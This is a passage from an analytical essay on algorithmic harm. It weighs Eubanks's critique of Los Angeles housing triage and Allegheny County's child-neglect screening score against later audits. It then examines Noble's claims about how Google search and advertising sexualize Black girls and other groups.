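The shortage would exist without the software, but the software adds the risk that the police will use the data it collects. The survey asks whether people trade sex for drugs or have an open warrant. Eubanks told Lebkowsky and Davidow that federal rules let agencies share some of this information with the police on an oral request, without a warrant. Sleeping in a park can bring a fine, and an unpaid fine can turn into a warrant, which gives the police a reason to search the records. Everyone who takes the survey runs this risk, though few get a home. Any resulting arrests would be harm by design, since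 they wouldn't depend on a wrong score. However, Pacific Standard points out that Eubanks gives no example of the police using the data.

In 2020, OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the survey, announced plans to phase it out. University researchers have since worked with Los Angeles's homelessness agency on a replacement, which may rank people more fairly but can't increase the amount of housing available.

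### Allegheny County's neglect score

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) when somebody calls the child-protection hotline about possible neglect. State law requires staff to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool affects only the other calls. It uses a county data warehouse with records from jails, probation, mental health services and benefit programmes. It estimates the chance that each child will enter foster care within two years and converts this into a score from 1 to 20.

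The ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, describes how the county used the scores. The highest score of any child determined the result for the whole household. If that score was 18 or more and the household had a child under 16, staff had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the tool. If no child scored above 12 and all were at least seven years old, the tool recommended not investigating. In other cases, the screener decided. Even among children with a score of 20, fewer than half were later removed from their homes.

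The developers used foster placement as a proxy because deaths and near-deaths from abuse were too rare to model. But the agency and the courts decide who is placed, so even a model that predicted placement perfectly would reproduce their mistakes and prejudices, and could fail at its stated aim of finding children in danger.

Eubanks objects mainly that the county's data warehouse records when parents turn to the county for help, but not when they hire a nanny or pay privately for addiction treatment. A quarter of the variables in the model's first version were direct measures of poverty, such as the use of food stamps. Eubanks therefore says the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting", a complaint she heard from parents.

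She also argues that the county was trying to remove racial bias at the wrong stage. People reported Black families to the hotline three times as often as white families, and biracial families four times as often. A 2010 study found that screeners then sent 69% of cases involving Black and biracial children for investigation, compared with 65% of those involving white children. Most of the disparity came from the callers, and limiting the screeners' discretion could remove a check on it.

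The county published a rebuttal in early 2018, denying that the tool targeted poor families. It also said that a high score did not automatically trigger an investigation, because a supervisor could stop it. Eubanks (2018) replied that a process that goes ahead unless somebody stops it is automatic. She quoted the county official Erin Dalton as saying, "We definitely oversample the poor," although Dalton also thought the data could help protect children. By Eubanks's reading of the county's figures, using public services raised the score for 55% of families. Staff dismissed 30% of the cases with the highest scores, which she called an unacceptable error rate. But the 30% measures only how often staff disagreed with the tool, and the tool may have been right in some of those cases.

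### Why 24% is not the error rate

The book also says the tool would make 3,600 wrong predictions in 15,000 reports. That is 24%, which suggests that Eubanks took the tool's AUC of 0.76 to mean that 76% of its predictions were right. But AUC ("area under the curve") measures ranking. An AUC of 0.76 means that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care had a 76% chance of having a higher score than a randomly chosen child who didn't. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

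The number of wrong predictions also depends on how common placement is and on how high a score must be to count as a prediction of placement. As an illustration, suppose that 1,500 of the 15,000 reports concern children who will enter foster care, and that the scores of each group follow a bell curve. The same model, with the same AUC of 0.76, would give these results:

| Reports flagged as high risk | False alarms | Missed placements | Total wrong |
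|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 (10%) |
| Top 15% | about 1,600 | about 860 | about 2,460 (16%) |
| Top half | about 6,270 | about 270 | about 6,540 (44%) |

Flagging nobody gives the fewest errors but protects no children. Eubanks disputed a claim in the New York Times Magazine that the tool was 90% accurate. That claim has the same problem, because in this example, predicting that no child would ever enter foster care would also be 90% accurate.

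### What later evaluations found

A more useful test is whether staff make better decisions with the tool than without it. The developers reported that screeners had previously dismissed almost a third of the children the tool would have scored as highest risk, and investigated almost half of those it would have scored as low risk. The county commissioned Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford to compare decisions made with and without the tool. He counted an investigation as unnecessary if it found no maltreatment and nobody reported the child again. He counted a dismissal as a probable mistake if somebody reported the child again. He found that with the tool, staff identified more children who needed help, and the gap between Black and white children in the rate of opened cases narrowed. These measures depend partly on whom people choose to report.

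The developers also compared scores with hospital records, which don't depend on the county's decisions. There were 14.5 injury cases per 100 children scoring 20, against 4.9 per 100 among those scoring 10 or less. This suggests the score picks up some real danger. But the count includes accidents, which poverty can also make more likely.

The ACLU audit was less favourable. The auditors obtained records of calls from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the model weights that the county had refused to give Eubanks. They found that the version in use in 2021 would have labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Scoring each child separately produced much smaller racial differences, so much of the gap came from the decision to give each household the highest score of any child in it. The auditors also retrained the model without juvenile probation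 records, which appeared for 27% of Black households and 9% of others. The AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have dropped these records and the model would have ranked risk almost as well.

Cheng and colleagues, whose study the audit summarizes, found that screeners' own decisions produced smaller racial disparities than strictly following the tool would have. This is compatible with Goldhaber-Fiebert's result, because he compared screeners using the tool with screeners working without it, while Cheng and colleagues compared screeners using the tool with the tool alone. Together, the studies support using the score as advice more than making it binding. By 2023 the county had moved to a third version of the tool, which included data on mental health diagnoses.

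### Good intentions and universal support

Eubanks thought readers would find Indiana a comfortable story because they could blame politicians and a corporation. She told Lebkowsky and Davidow that she added Los Angeles and Allegheny County because they were "some of the BEST systems we have, not the worst." Their designers cared about the people they served, were mostly open about how the tools worked and kept them under public control. She wanted to know why such systems still punished the poor. She argues that intent is "much less important than impact", and that a neutral tool in an unequal society will tend to make inequality worse. She compares it to a car built without gears, which will crash in San Francisco whatever its designer intended.

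The Pacific Standard reviewer objects that the technology's role is often unclear. The reviewer argues that the computers in Indiana were "window dressing" for austerity and that the main problem in Los Angeles was the lack of housing. Only Allegheny County's pooling of records seemed new to the reviewer. Davis, in SIAM News, similarly calls Indiana's failure almost entirely organizational. Wu and Meyer's study can't separate the effects of the software from those of losing caseworkers, because the affected counties went through both changes at the same time. Lebkowsky, who had worked on welfare eligibility in Texas in the 1980s and 1990s, recalled software there that worked well alongside caseworkers, which suggests that losing the caseworkers did more damage in Indiana than the computers did.

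Eubanks rejects the division between technology and people because people build tools for particular purposes. You can paint a barn with a hammer, she says, but you'll do a terrible job. Her answer is fair for Indiana, where the state used the task queue to do without caseworkers, but weaker for Los Angeles, where there were too few homes for any method of allocation to work.

Eubanks proposes testing people less and supporting them more. She cites research showing that 51% of Americans spend some time in poverty between the ages of 20 and 64, and that nearly two-thirds use means-tested aid at some point. She therefore wants "universal floors", including fully funded public programmes and good pay. In her 2013 post, she pointed to Social Security, which automates its payments successfully because it calculates credits without having to verify income or readiness for work.

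Without a means test, nobody could lose benefits over a missing payslip, and if Los Angeles had enough housing, it would have little need to rank people for it. The remedy would do less for Allegheny County. If families had more money, there might be fewer calls about neglect, but the county would still have to decide which calls to investigate.

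## Noble: search results shaped by advertising

In autumn 2010, Safiya Noble typed "black girls" into Google while looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The first result was a pornographic website. In *Google Search*, Noble (2013) examined the first page of results for the same words on September 18, 2011. Five of the first ten sexualized Black girls. Three were blogs about Black women's social or cultural life, and one was for Black Girls, a British band of white men. All the advertisements beside the results were pornographic or highly sexual.

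### From links and clicks to the first page

Noble's explanation starts with PageRank, the system that Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, modelled on academic citations. Each web page passes a share of its own score to the pages it links to, so a site rises if many others link to it, especially popular ones. The results people click on also affect later rankings. Companies therefore hire specialists in *search engine optimization*, who rewrite pages and arrange links to push a site up the list. They can also buy advertisements beside the results for chosen keywords and pay Google for each click.

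In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble (2018) argues that this process favours powerful commercial interests and the majority. People looking for pornography would outnumber Black girls even if every Black girl searched for herself. "Google creates advertising algorithms, not information algorithms," Noble writes. She also cites a paper Brin and Page wrote as graduate students, in which they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

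Google keeps its algorithm secret, but court records have since confirmed that clicks are important in ranking results. A filing in the US government's antitrust case, reposted as *Here’s Why Scale Is Vital for Search Engines*, quotes an internal Google document about working around "our inability to understand documents". Google recorded how people reacted to pages and relied most heavily on clicks to rank them. The court's 2025 opinion, excerpted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, adds that Google trains a system called Navboost on 13 months of user data.

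There is much less evidence that advertising money changes the unpaid results. Noble says it does, though she conceded in 2013 that outsiders can't see the algorithm. Google denies it, and said on an old help page, reprinted in Search Engine Land's *No, Buying Ads Still Won't Help You With Google's Free Listings*, that advertising neither helps nor hurts a site's ranking. Google has an interest in saying so, but clicks alone could have produced the results Noble saw.

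Suppose 1,000 people search for "black girls". Of these, 600 want pornography and 400, including a twelve-year-old girl, want something else. A porn site would get clicks from half of the 600 if it were ranked first, and a coding club for Black girls would get clicks from 60% of the 400 if it were ranked first. Either site would get half as many clicks if it were ranked second.

| Site | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place | Usefulness to the girl, out of 10 |
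|---|---|---|---|
| Porn site | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Coding club | 240 | 120 | 9 |

Ranking by expected clicks puts the porn site first, even though the club would be more useful to the girl. The porn site may also stay first after tastes change. If each group had 500 people, the club would get 300 clicks in first place, compared with 250 for the porn site. But the club would get only 150 clicks in second place, so a search engine that simply counted clicks would never swap them. Search companies try to correct for this feedback loop.

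No advertiser has paid for anything in this example. Clicks are a proxy for usefulness, and they are a poor one for the girl because most of the people clicking want something different. A search engine's designers could instead take into account who would be harmed by a wrong guess. An adult looking for porn who gets the coding club can add the word "porn" and search again, whereas searching again doesn't help a child who has already seen the porn site. Google's *Automated systems built for protection* now describes a similar rule, under which its ranking limits explicit results unless the user is searching for them, even with the SafeSearch filter switched off.

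### "Not just a glitch in the system"

Noble argues that algorithmic oppression is "not just a glitch in the system" but "fundamental to the operating system of the web". She objects to the word "glitch" because it implies that the rest of the system is nearly perfect. She compares algorithmic oppression to redlining, in which American banks refused loans in Black neighbourhoods or charged more for them. She uses the term *technological redlining* for digital decisions that profile people by race and reinforce inequality.

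Yet Noble also calls her cases "data failures" and asks how Google could "completely fail" to provide reliable information about women and people of colour without suffering for it. She blames "either willful neglect or a profit imperative" and doesn't choose between them. In 2013 she set aside what Google and its advertisers intended, much as Eubanks put impact above intent. But whether the cause is neglect or profit affects the remedy. A company may fix a problem it has neglected once people complain, but it has a reason to keep one it profits from.

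Profit can't explain one of the cases in her book. In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that the new Google Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the label "Gorillas". A senior Google employee replied to him about two hours later and soon promised a fix, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The label earned Google nothing and embarrassed it badly. In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), former employees attributed the error to having too few Black people in the training images and too few employees try the feature before its release.

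This harm came from an error, since an accurate app would not have insulted anybody. Neglect explains the error better than profit does. A company is more likely to overlook such an error if it would harm few of the people who build and test the product, although that doesn't make the neglect deliberate.

Google responded by stopping the app from labelling gorillas at all. When The New York Times tested the app with 44 images in 2023, the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Apple's app had almost the same gap. Google said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", which is reasonable, but blocking them also prevents users from seeing whether the underlying recognition has improved. The problem persists elsewhere. *Dear Apple Photos* (PetaPixel, 2025) complains that Apple's app confused the writer's late grandmother, a Black woman born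 in Ghana, with his wife's late dog.

### What the repair showed

Noble writes that by August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm and pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls", though searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned it. It is unclear when and why the results improved. She writes in her 2013 article that the top result at the end of 2012 was a site called Black Girls Are Easy. Dave, in the March 2022 Reuters report *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'*, writes that the results improved after that article.

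Google improved the results while continuing to sell advertising, which suggests that its business model hadn't made the earlier results unavoidable. It later went beyond fixing individual queries. Dave reported that Google had cut explicit results by 30% in a year for "latina teenager" and other searches related to ethnicity, sexual preference and gender. Google used a language model called BERT to better judge whether people were looking for explicit material.

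But the delay supports Noble's suspicion that Google fixes whatever attracts criticism. Results for "latina teenager" improved about a decade after those for "black girls", and three years after the actress Natalie Morales complained publicly about the results for "Latina teen". Like the employers O'Neil describes, who let profit stand in for truth, Google itself had little financial reason to look for the problem. By 2020 Noble doubted that most of Google's engineers knew "what part of the code to fix".

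Google's repair of the sexualized results counts against the strongest version of Noble's thesis, that search funded by advertising cannot avoid producing them. It does not show that Google would have made the change without public pressure.

### Beyond a handful of searches

Noble says she used "only a handful of illustrative searches". She interprets them in light of the history of race and gender. This interpretation helps explain why a result is demeaning but can't establish how common such results are. She also chose the searches herself, so readers can't tell how many searches with unremarkable results she might have found. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing queries according to a rule. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how platforms prioritize colonial content, took search terms from Google Trends and translated them into Russian and Kyrgyz.

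The Markup (2020) tested Google's Keyword Planner, which suggests search terms to advertisers. "Black girls" produced 435 suggestions, of which Google's filter flagged 203 as "adult ideas". Many of the other 232 were also pornographic. Phrases for Latina and Asian girls, and for Black, Latino and Asian boys, also produced mostly pornographic suggestions, while "White girls" and "White boys" produced none. Google said its filter "did not work as intended" and blocked such combinations. Noble had first criticized Google's search results in a magazine eight years earlier.

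LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that Google was reflecting what was on the internet. She said porn companies had probably produced more material matching "Black girls" than people writing for young Black women had. Noble replied that many Black communities were online but that search engines didn't reflect how they represented themselves. In her book, she also rejects the idea that Google only reflects the web, pointing out that it filters out Nazi material in Germany and France, where the law requires it, and so can control what it shows. Google didn't explain the blank results for white children, which are hard to attribute to the web's content because the web has plenty of pornography featuring white people.

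The largest test of Noble's claims about advertising, *Foreign beauties want to meet you* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2022), covered 1,694 queries, each combining one of 242 national, ethnic, regional and religious terms with one of seven words such as "women", "men" and "girls". Urman and Makhortykh ran the searches repeatedly through servers in the United States and Ireland in July and August 2020. In both countries, more than 80% of the advertisements appeared on searches about women, and more than 90% of all advertisements led to dating or "mail-order bride" websites. Searches for "Ukrainian females" returned about seven advertisements each. The searches with the most advertisements were, on the whole, no more popular than searches with none, so advertisers weren't just targeting the most popular searches.

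Google was taking money to show bride websites to people who had typed only "Ukrainian women", which is good evidence for part of Noble's argument. The harm was by design, because the advertisements appeared on the searches the advertisers had paid for.

The audit supports Noble less on unpaid results. In the United States, websites that advertised made up 2.9% of the unpaid links on searches with advertisements and 2.3% on other searches. In Ireland there was no significant difference. The American difference doesn't show that advertising raises a website's rank, because a dating company may optimize its pages for the same words it advertises on. Urman and Makhortykh say their method can't identify the cause. They also found that Google had removed sexualized results from the first page for "Black girls" and urged it to do the same for other groups.

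Image generators can show whether sexualization occurs without advertising, because nobody bids for keywords in them. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) used an automatic detector to rate pictures made by Stable Diffusion. The average "sexy" score was 0.63 for Latin American women, 0.11 for women from the UK and 0.04 for men. Training data probably explains much of this. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) searched LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, and found that even words weakly associated with women returned pornography. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on a larger collection from the same organization. These findings weaken Noble's explanation based on advertising, but they support her broader view that racism and sexism pervade the web.

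*Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of Google's images of Holocaust victims, found that adult women appeared less often than men. The researchers had expected women and children to be over-represented, but neither was.

### Regulation, break-up and public search

Noble wants governments to regulate large technology companies and break them up. She says the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, should oversee how corporations control information. She also wants alternatives to commercial search and designers educated in "the histories of marginalized people", as quoted in Leonardo's review of her book.

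The courts have since agreed with her that Google is a monopolist. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) restated his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. He barred exclusive contracts but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system, according to PPC Land's *google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*. The case concerned how Google reached its users and did not address how it represented Black girls. A smaller rival that sold advertising and ranked pages by clicks would have similar incentives. *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness* (2016) collected images of "beautiful" and "ugly" women from Google and its competitor Bing and found negative stereotypes of Black women.

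Regulating search results is difficult in the United States because, as Noble acknowledges, the law protects even racist and sexist speech. Advertising is an easier place to start, since Google already decides which advertisements to accept. Urman and Makhortykh suggest keeping bride websites off general searches such as "Ukrainian women" while allowing them on searches for women to marry.

A public search engine could do without advertising, but it would still need a way to rank pages. If it used clicks, the girl in the invented example would still see the porn site first. Public institutions have also misrepresented people. Noble shows that the subject headings of the Library of Congress and the Dewey Decimal System demeaned women, Black people and Jews, among others. The staff of a public search engine would have to decide when to overrule the clicks, and the people represented in its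 results would need a way to challenge those decisions.
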